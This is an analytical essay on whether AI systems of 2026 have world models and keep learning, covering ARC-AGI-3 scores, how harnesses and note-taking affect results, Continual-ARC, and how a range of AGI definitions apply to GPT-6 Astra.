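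This does not contradict the evidence from Othello-GPT, since a network can use a world model for one task and not rely on it when it learns another. The orbit network was trained only on positions, while large language models are also trained on physics textbooks, so the experiment is weak evidence about what language models have learned. It does provide strong evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law.

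### Video and intervention

In 2025 Florian Bordes and his colleagues at Meta released IntPhys 2, which tests whether a system understands how everyday objects behave. It uses computer-generated videos of possible and impossible events, and the system has to tell them apart. An object might disappear behind a screen, for example, or pass through a wall. The method comes from studies of infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. Guessing gives a score of 50%. Most models scored about that on complex scenes, while people got nearly all of them right.

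Those results describe models from mid-2025. A wrong answer may also come from poor vision, since a model that examines only some frames of a video can miss the moment an object vanishes. Even a perfect score would show only that a system can recognise impossible events, not that it can predict the effects of its own actions.

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that observation is not enough. Suppose an agent has three possible actions, and its world model predicts that all of them lead to a worthless result. The agent considers only two of them and, because they look equally bad, always takes the first. That action is in fact worthless, so the model's prediction about it is correct every time. Unless a tester makes the agent try something else, she cannot learn what the other actions would do, or whether the agent does badly because of its model or its limited search.

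### Three grades of world model

A system can have a world model in at least three senses, which the robot and its sticking door illustrate.

- **A decodable model.** Someone can work out from the robot that a push opens the door 70% of the time.
- **A guiding model.** The robot uses this information to choose its route. If an engineer changed the stored figure to 5%, it would go another way.
- **A self-correcting model.** The hinge rusts, and a push now works only 20% of the time. The robot notices that its predictions are failing and changes them.

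LeCun's and Sutton's designs explicitly call for a world model. The other definitions need one only if their tasks do.

| Definition or proposal | Model it needs in practice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, Nilsson's employment test | Decodable | Long jobs involve choices between uncertain plans |
| Morris and colleagues | Decodable, with some self-correction | The system must learn new skills |
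| Hendrycks and colleagues | Decodable, with corrections that last for days | The system must retain what it learns |
| Legg and Hutter | Self-correcting within each environment | The agent isn't told which environment it is in |
| ARC Prize | Self-correcting during each new task | The system must work out unfamiliar rules |
| LeCun's architecture | Guiding and self-correcting | It compares plans by their predicted results and learns from its errors |
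| Sutton's OaK | Guiding, and self-correcting throughout the system's life | It plans with a model it has learned, and every part of it keeps learning |
| Pei Wang | Self-correcting throughout the system's life | New experience can always change what it expects |

There is good evidence that competent systems contain decodable world models. Richens and colleagues proved that agents competent enough at goals with many steps must have them, and probes found one in a small network that nobody had designed to have it. A competence definition that includes long and uncertain tasks therefore covers part of what LeCun wants.

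There is also direct evidence that some systems use world models to guide their behavior, but it covers fewer systems. Changing Othello-GPT's internal record of the board changed its moves, and V-JEPA 2 chose a robot arm's movements by predicting their results. The theorem comes close to this kind of evidence because it shows that a model can be recovered from the agent's choices, but it does not show that the agent uses anything like a model to make them.

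None of these studies found a self-correcting model. The theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, and Othello-GPT's weights were fixed when Li and his colleagues examined it. The orbit network got further training but did not learn the right law.

Theory suggests that some tasks require a world model. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. For example, if two hotels have identical lobbies but the lift is on the left in one and on the right in the other, a porter who works in both can't tell from the lobby which way to go. He has to remember something from earlier that tells him which hotel he is in. Yamin and colleagues prove that any agent that does nearly as well as possible in every such environment must keep this information in memory. But their agent only has to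 work out which environment it is in, and it could forget everything when the task ends.

Richens and colleagues also accept that some learning during use will be necessary where an accurate model can't feasibly be learned in advance. This is close to Sutton's argument that the world is too big to learn beforehand. The fixed expert could therefore have an excellent guiding model of a thousand jobs and still keep pushing the rusted door, unless it could correct itself within its context. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote out models of ARC Prize's games as it played them, may be able to correct itself in this way while its context lasts.

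## Whether learning from context and notes is enough

A model with fixed weights can still correct a mistaken belief about a door if the correction stays in its context or in a file it reads later. For Sutton this isn't enough, because the weights never change. Legg and Hutter would accept it, since they put no conditions on what happens inside an agent. The disagreement mattered less when models were bad at learning from context in unfamiliar situations. Some became very good at it during 2026, and the clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ARC Prize released in March.

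### Games without instructions

At each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player gets a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The games don't list the objects or state the rules or the goal, and they offer no partial reward for progress, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Suppose a player presses a key and a small blue square moves up one place. She presses it again, and the square stops against a grey bar, which turns yellow. The bar might be a door, a switch or an enemy, and she can find out only by trying something else.

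ARC Prize designed the games to test four abilities, and she needs all of them. She has to explore, because she won't learn what the bar does until she acts on it. She has to use what she sees to build a model that predicts what other actions would do. She has to work out the goal with very little feedback about whether she is right. Then she has to plan how to reach it, and change the plan when something unexpected happens.

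Before the launch, about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. If the baseline is 30 actions, a system that completes the level in 30 or fewer gets full marks, and one that takes 60 gets less. A total of 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level.

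Most people would score well below 100% on ARC-AGI-3. A player who is slower than the median on one level loses marks, and she can't make up for them by being faster on another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The Decoder reported at the launch that anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps others private for its official scores, so that no model can have memorised them.

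### From half a per cent to a perfect score

Every leading model that ARC Prize tested in March scored below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. It traced their failures to three recurring errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

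GPT-6 Astra followed in September with its two very different scores. By mid-November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a model above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the lower scores that three of the later models got with the standard harness.

| Model | Month listed | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
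| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns rank the models differently. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, where the model decides what to write down for later, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads when its harness preserves more of its earlier work. Choosing good notes therefore seems to be a separate ability from playing well.

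Some models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous set of puzzles, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to find the clues instead of being given them all at the start. A different harness might have raised the ARC-AGI-3 score, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

ARC Prize also runs a competition for open-source systems. Its rules forbid internet access during the test, which excludes the large commercial models. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December. Nobody won the $700,000 Grand Prize, which requires a score of 100% according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* page.

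### Why a record of earlier steps matters so much

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten commercial video games. Its researchers watched some of the attempts and saw the model think for a long time about each move and make little progress. They found that the official harness was much of the cause.

That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. If it worked out on move 12 that yellow bars were doors, and the notes didn't include this, it had to work it out again on move 13. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the history could hold only about 40 grids.

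OpenAI then ran the model with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, so forgetting had caused some of what looked like poor reasoning. The model also produced about a sixth as many tokens, and OpenAI found that it thought more briefly about each move because it could build on what it had already worked out.

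ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the same two methods. The foundation ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
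| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More thinking usually helped a great deal with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, presumably because a model that keeps its earlier conclusions doesn't need to work them out again. The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the model did no private reasoning and the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. There was little reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably came from keeping better track of what had already happened in the game.

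The adapter also cut token use by 49% on the games that Astra solved both with and without it, and made Astra's runs more than three times as fast overall.

The software around Astra explains only part of the 99.9%, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the score to it. GPT-5.6 Sol used the same two methods in July and reached only 38.3%, on public games that had been easier for it than the hidden ones. The adapter contains no information about any game, so a model has to discover things itself before the adapter can preserve them.

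Zeng and colleagues built a more elaborate harness, Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it has seen so far, and plan with it. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games. The researchers reran any game on which it scored below 80, using more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. The same weights scored 13%, 38% or 95% on the same games, depending on the harness. Schema's designers supplied a method for learning and left the model to find the rules. Pei Wang also allows this division of labour, since he builds rules of inference into NARS.

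Chollet thinks general settings are fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are open to every customer. He told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but he accepts this if the testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and says a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

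The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people. The human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage. But the adapter also makes it harder to see what the model has learned, because only OpenAI can read the reasoning it preserves, whereas anyone can read the notes that Astra writes under the standard harness.

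### The notation that Astra devised

Astra's visible notes show in some detail how it learned. ARC Prize had seen other models keep notes on the games, but Astra's were unusually precise and compact. It invented a shorthand for each game as it played.

In one game, coloured mechanisms grow, shrink and rotate when the player clicks the right controls. Astra recorded the controls' positions in entries such as `rotate=(49,18)`, for the control that turns a mechanism. Its plans, such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, list in order how long to make each mechanism, identified by its colour number (here 8 or 10). In another game it wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it faces.

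These notes reduce a grid of 4,096 coloured squares to one line containing only what affects the next few moves. LeCun wants a world model to discard irrelevant detail similarly, but he expects it to use lists of numbers inside a network rather than symbols in a text file.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It added a second for combat and a third for moving patrols when it met them, and a fourth that compared its predictions with what happened. The third program built on the first two, so Astra's learning within this one game was cumulative in Thórisson's sense. The fourth is a clear example of a self-correcting model. Human testers had no such tools, so these runs are a poor guide to how Astra compares with a person, but they show what it learned and in what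 order.

### Agents that learn only from files

Much smaller systems can learn in a similar way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that uses an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit on a single graphics card. While playing, the entry learns only through its context and its own files.

The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It then records in files which rules it has confirmed, which guesses it has ruled out, and any scripts it may reuse. When its context fills up, a new one starts and the files carry over. An entry of this kind scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard within the nine-hour limit.

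Recording the failed guesses is a sensible precaution. A chemist who writes down only the reactions that worked will eventually repeat one that didn't, and a model whose context has just restarted is even more likely to repeat its failures.

No weights changed in response to the test games. In one of the entries Frieder selected for ARC-AGI-3, the system switched to a second set of weights after six hours, but those had been trained by reinforcement learning beforehand. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the results, which depended on many design and training choices. The agent needed the files to keep what it had learned, but files alone would not have made a weak model good at the games.

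### The case that this is learning

Each hidden game has rules that the model has never seen. In a successful run, the model works out the rules, retains them for as long as it needs them, and uses them to win. Astra did this with 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out how to play a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

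A sceptic can reply that Astra may have started with a great deal of relevant knowledge. A developer could train a model on the 25 public games, or on thousands of imitations. Spiesberger and colleagues found that practice on the kind of problem a benchmark uses raises a model's scores on problems it has never seen. Such practice would count against the model in Chollet's ratio.

Astra still learned during the games, although the suspicion is reasonable as an account of how it became a good player. If Astra had known the answers before it started, it would not have needed to remember the earlier part of each game. But its score at maximum effort fell by more than a third when it had to rely on its own notes, so most of the information it needed must have come from playing.

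Where the learning is stored also makes little difference to the system's users. A nurse who checks a patient's allergies in the notes before giving an injection is as safe as one who remembers them. In a 1998 paper, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook he always carries. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address that other people would recall. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he relies on it as others rely on their brains. If they are right, it is hard to discount a model's files merely because they are outside the network.

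### The case that it is not enough

People in ARC Prize's tests attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or around ten minutes per game. Unlike learning to be a nurse, a game that short leaves little time for early notes to become misleading, or for the files to grow so long that the model can't find the relevant information.

The games are also deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In the example of the sticking door, a robot needed many attempts to learn that a push works 70% of the time. In a deterministic game, one push is enough to show whether pushing works in that situation, and the result fits on one line of a file. The evidence in most jobs is less clear. A teacher who tries a new explanation with one class can't tell from their test marks whether the explanation helped, and a confident note to herself might do more harm than no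 note.

The most serious limitation is that each game starts afresh. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page says that the standard harness carries a model's notes forward "throughout the environment", meaning until the game ends. ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore don't show whether a model that has played a hundred games learns the next one faster, or whether it would still know the rules of the first one a month later. Sutton's and Thórisson's proposals are mostly about this longer-term learning.

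### A person who cannot form new memories

Henry Molaison's case tests both views. After his operation in 1953, he could hold a conversation and keep a number in mind by repeating it to himself, but he forgot the number as soon as something distracted him. He might have managed one of ARC Prize's shorter games in a quiet room, but the next day he would have had to start again, with no memory of it.

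Molaison was still intelligent, so a model may be intelligent too, even if it forgets the game by tomorrow. But his case gives much less support to the claim that such a model has everything a general intelligence needs. He had the operation at 27 and lived to 82. In those 55 years he could not train for a new profession, get to know a new colleague or follow a long legal dispute. He could use what he had learned before the operation but add very little to it. A model whose training has ended is in a similar position. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in 2025 for the same reason, although it did well in many other domains.

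Notes help a model more than a notebook would have helped Molaison. He would have needed to remember that the notebook existed and to reread it after every interruption, and a year's entries would have taken him days to read. Software can load the right file into a model's context every time, and the model can read hundreds of pages in seconds. With good notes, a model could follow the legal dispute quite well.

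But Molaison could still acquire skills through practice, which a fixed model with a notebook can't do. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. This is difficult at first because the hand seems to move the wrong way. He improved steadily over three days, although each day he had no memory of having tried it before.

The model has the opposite pattern. Its files can record that it traced a star on Tuesday and that it should move left when the mirror makes right look correct, but practice doesn't make the underlying network better at tracing. If that is the important difference, notes should work well for anything a system can put into words, such as the rule of a puzzle it will meet again. They should help less with abilities that people improve mainly by practice, such as spotting what kind of rule an unfamiliar puzzle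 is likely to have.

### Two hundred puzzles in a row

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested almost exactly this by giving AI systems a series of 200 puzzles from the first ARC benchmark, in which the player works out a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Each of the 25 rules came up eight times, usually in short bursts with long gaps between them. The grid was new each time, so a system could reuse a rule it had already worked out but not an earlier answer.

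A system received one penalty point for each worked example it requested and each wrong answer, and 16 for failing a puzzle. After the series, the researchers stopped all further learning and gave the system 100 new puzzles with familiar rules and 100 with new rules. They compared its penalty points with those of an identical system whose memory they wiped before every puzzle. If the system with the wiped memory averaged eight points per puzzle and the other averaged two, the reduction was 75%.

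They tested two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3 Flash.

| Model and what it kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, its own notes | −1% | Little or nothing |
| Qwen, a store of the examples it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen, weights trained on GLM's answers | 57% | 29% |
| GLM, its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM, its own notes, with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |

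Without guidance, both models took poor notes. A simple list of the examples they had already seen would have worked better. When the researchers told GLM to write, check and store a program for each rule, its saving on familiar rules rose to 74%. But a program written for one rule doesn't solve another, and even these notes gave no clear advantage on new rules, where the 7% saving was within the margin of error.

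Training the weights did make Qwen clearly better at rules it had never encountered. It improved further when the researchers trained one copy on the puzzles of two or four users at once, which gave it more variety to learn from. These results fit what Molaison's case would suggest, and they are good evidence that notes and changes to the weights serve different functions.

The experiment supports Sutton less than the table suggests. Qwen learned by imitating a stronger model, which was reading expert guidance that Qwen couldn't see, rather than by trial and error. Training failed when Lenton and colleagues tried reinforcement learning or had Qwen learn from its own answers. The successful method therefore depended on a teacher and on engineers who had prepared the lessons, while developmental researchers want a machine that learns without that kind of preparation.

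These models are also far weaker than Astra. GLM took much better notes than Qwen once it had guidance, and a stronger model might think of the procedure without being told. It might also write more general notes, such as a list of the most common types of rule and a quick way to check for each. Astra's shorthand suggests that it could write such notes, but because each game starts afresh, the results can't show whether they would help with the next one.

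### What to keep and what to throw away

Long-running agents must also decide which information will matter later. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on *CL-Bench*, another 2026 benchmark, keeping everything in the context worked better than several purpose-built memory systems. A memory system has to select what to keep before it is clear what will be useful, and it can't recover what it has discarded.

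Files relieve some of this pressure because they have no fixed limit. An agent can keep a full record and search it when a question comes up. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and her co-authors won first place for research papers in the December competition with a method of this kind. Their system stores everything the model has seen and done, and the model writes code to search it.

Searching notes works well when something in the task indicates what to look for. If a client's dislike of long emails is recorded only in the notes, an agent will search for it only when prompted to check the client's email preferences. People often recall such things without trying. Developers can imitate this by having software search the notes automatically before each task, but the software then needs its own way to determine what is relevant.

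A complete record can also be used to improve training, and Frieder's system saved an exact copy of its runs for later use as training data. An agent could learn from its notes during the day and have its weights updated from the same records overnight, which is close to the two-stage remedy that Legg described. People who think notes are enough could accept such a system, as could those who think the weights must change, and they would then disagree only about which part made it work.

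### ARC Prize's next test

ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation and accepts that it can efficiently build a model of an unfamiliar game and reach a goal that nobody has explained. It still does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a full score would not be proof of AGI. The warning is more credible because it came before any model was close to one, so the foundation can't be accused of inventing it to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

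The foundation is considering how to test whether an AI can improve itself and whether it can innovate without a fixed goal. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

Such a test would address the complaint that the games are closed, but not necessarily the complaint that nothing carries over. A system could invent something in an afternoon and remember nothing about it the next morning. The foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill that a human can acquire, and many of those take people years to learn. A simple first step would be to let systems keep their files or updated weights from one game to the next, and check whether they learn the hundredth game in fewer actions than the first.

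## What each definition says about the systems of late 2026

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to the Australian technology publication Information Age, he said people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra. He was less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold for AGI. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

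In March, Huang defined AGI to the podcaster Lex Fridman as AI that could create a $1 billion company. He did not mention that definition in September, as Roytburg reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested that it was "sort of" here.

### The replies

Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. These interests are good reasons to ask for evidence, but they don't show that the claim is false.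 Marcus's reputation is also at stake, because he has publicly bet that AI will not reach a related standard by the end of 2027.

Walsh is confident that someone will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human cognitive ability, but not a claim based on the Charter's definition, which covers only most economically valuable work.

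People who define AGI differently can agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, as Agüera y Arcas and Pei Wang probably would. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves it has not, because a machine that had crossed the threshold would have ended the argument, but this would follow only if everyone had the same threshold in mind.

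### What testers have measured

The AGI Society assessed Astra against tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since 1950. For some of these, the only evidence comes from earlier GPT models. Two examples are Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. Later models can usually pass tests that earlier ones passed, but the imitation game could be an exception. If OpenAI tuned Astra to sound less like a person, Astra might do worse at the game without being less capable.

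Astra's results are strongest in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model has also helped solve long-standing open problems. The Next Web (2026) and EconoTimes (2026) give OpenAI's figures for Astra and its predecessor.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Scientific workflows | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work by typed commands) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
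| OSWorld 2.0 (use of ordinary software) | 65.7% | 72.6% |

The gain on OSWorld looks small, but Astra took about 40 minutes per task where Sol took 75. Brockman told Stratechery that computer use matters because developers previously had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted a model to operate, and many programs couldn't be connected at all. A model that can use a screen, keyboard and mouse can at least attempt most office work. He also said that some of the instructions OpenAI wrote to show its models how to do things now make Astra perform worse. This is some evidence against Kriuk's complaint that people still have to adapt large models to each task.

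Critics doubt how much these scores show. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers and benchmark creators warn that Astra's records depend on heavily optimised prompts, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch. Optimisation can't explain all of Astra's results, because it did far better than Sol on ARC Prize's games even with the foundation's standard harness. Earlier in the year, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued more broadly, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that claims of AGI confuse benchmark scores with real-world flexibility.

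### Work without supervision

The results on longer and messier work support that objection. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and, even with tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Neither score shows that Astra is worse than people, since a typical person would do very badly on Humanity's Last Exam. But an employer could not leave Astra unsupervised on work like that in AutomationBench, where it failed more than half the time.

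Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. A firm that can easily check the result may accept the 50% rate, because it can discard failures and try again, but one that has to rely on the result needs 80% or higher. The Charter does not specify what success rate a "highly autonomous" system must reach.

OpenAI's work on its own chip is an example of the first kind. According to Stratechery, the company let one of its models spend the last month before a deadline improving the design, without reading every change it made. Engineers could allow this because they had built the design process so that software could verify the results. They later found improvements from their own list that they would never have got round to making.

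Running a shop has no such check. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI managed by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in four months. The loss alone proves little, since many new shops lose money under human managers, but the late rent and careless approvals suggest poor judgement. The shop also falls far short of the $1 billion company in Huang's definition.

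Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. He asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". GPT-5.6 is Astra's predecessor, so his experience is only weak evidence about Astra.

Halperin also proposes looking for evidence of AGI in the economy. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, he argues, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. He cites research that found the opposite around major model releases, when long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average. This is reasonable evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, but weaker evidence of what the models can do, because a capable system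 may spread slowly or face legal obstacles. Employment figures are mixed and have the same limitation. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff, but also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected.

### One model or several systems

Within days of the September statements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society uses this case to warn against crediting one model with what several have done.

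Having two AI models doesn't give a company one system with the abilities of both, just as employing a mathematician and a driver doesn't give it one employee who can do both jobs. However, several models can form one system if they work together without a person choosing between them. Musser notes that language models can now call on other programs to make up for their weaknesses. If Astra could recognise that a problem was too hard, pass it to the stronger model and use the answer, it would be fair to say that the combination had both abilities, but a claim of AGI would then have to be about the combination.

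The distinction matters most for physical work, which critics often cite. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI*, a monograph dated 19 October 2026, describes physical AI as still needing to advance from "narrow automation" towards machines that generalise. It discusses household and other daily services as a move away from single-purpose equipment, and lists long-term prediction and continual improvement among the unsolved problems for robots' world models. A robot that can do general housework in any home would go well beyond what the monograph describes.

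Driverless cars have advanced further, though only within one occupation. The AGI Society cites Waymo's comparisons of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers as a benchmark for autonomous driving. Robinson (2026) notes in *Nvidia says AGI is here, OpenAI says slow down* that the American road-safety regulator was investigating Tesla's driverless taxi, the Cybercab, in September, though an investigation does not establish that the car is unsafe. Even a perfect safety record would not be evidence about Astra, which doesn't drive the car.

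Morris and colleagues require only cognitive tasks, so the lack of a capable household robot doesn't count against Astra under their definition. It counts heavily against it on Nilsson's employment test and on the coffee test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to go into a stranger's house and make coffee.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks. Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, wins if AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on progress in hardware and robotics.

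| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

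A system that did everything in the first two rows would have completed only six tasks, so it would still need two from the last row. Hardly any human could pass. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and that Marcus moved to this list after helping to write the definition based on a well-educated adult. The objection is fair if eight tasks are a requirement for AGI. But Marcus and Brundage said only that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality, so by their wording failure would not show that a system lacks it.

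Roytburg's article presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete. Halperin concludes that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin may be right, but the list can't show it, because most well-educated adults couldn't write an Oscar-calibre screenplay either.

Astra has made some progress on the list. It quickly learns ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, but these are abstract and turn-based, whereas the task covers almost any video game. It formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, but under a later clarification of the bet, a system must succeed on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proof might count as a Nobel-calibre discovery, but a different model found it. The rules of the bet allow more than one system and some tailoring to each task, as long as the tasks don't require ten completely separate systems. Marcus predicted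 that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to the forecast round-up *2025 in AI predictions*. A panel of judges will settle the bet and may take months to decide.

### The verdicts

The table applies each definition to Astra as OpenAI released it. "Not yet testable" means nobody has devised a suitable test or published the necessary results. Legg and Hutter's measure is missing because it sets no threshold for AGI.

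| Definition or proposal | Standard | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Follows new instructions and uses ordinary software | Often fails at long tasks, though the standard allows for this | Met |
| Chen and his colleagues, second tier | Olympiad gold, doctoral-level problem solving, competent practical and creative reasoning | 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier | Goertzel finds no creative spark | Met |
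| OpenAI's Charter | Highly autonomous and better than people at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not yet testable |
| Nilsson, full marks | Does all ordinary jobs acceptably | Can attempt most office work | Cannot clean a house | Not met |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Equals the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks and learns new skills | Mathematics and unfamiliar games | No comparison with skilled adults across most tasks | Not yet testable |
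| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Learns new games and formalised a major proof | No results for most of the tasks | Not yet testable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten domains | GPT-5 already had full marks in two | No evidence of lasting memory without external tools | Not met |
| Google DeepMind's framework | At least the median adult in ten faculties | Strong reasoning | No representative human baselines | Not yet testable |
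| ARC Prize | Learns any human skill as efficiently as people | Beat the median player on 96% of game levels | Evidence only from short games with fixed rules | Not yet testable |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Can become better than people at any human task | Learned games in fewer actions than people | Cannot learn physical work without a capable robot | Not met |
| Bennett | Adapts as generally as a human scientist | 64.6% on scientific workflows | No evidence that it can run a research programme alone | Not yet testable |
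| Pei Wang | Adapts throughout its life despite too little knowledge and time | Works out unfamiliar rules as it plays | Discards what it learned after each game | Not met, unless saved files count as part of the system |
| Sutton | Keeps learning after release | Can use notes from earlier work | Its weights stay fixed | Not met |
| Dupoux, LeCun and Malik | Decides for itself what and how to learn | Built its own tools during games | Engineers chose its training | Not met |

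The Charter's row could change soonest. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. A high score would considerably strengthen the case that Astra meets the Charter's definition, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because the definition also requires autonomy, which GDPval doesn't test.

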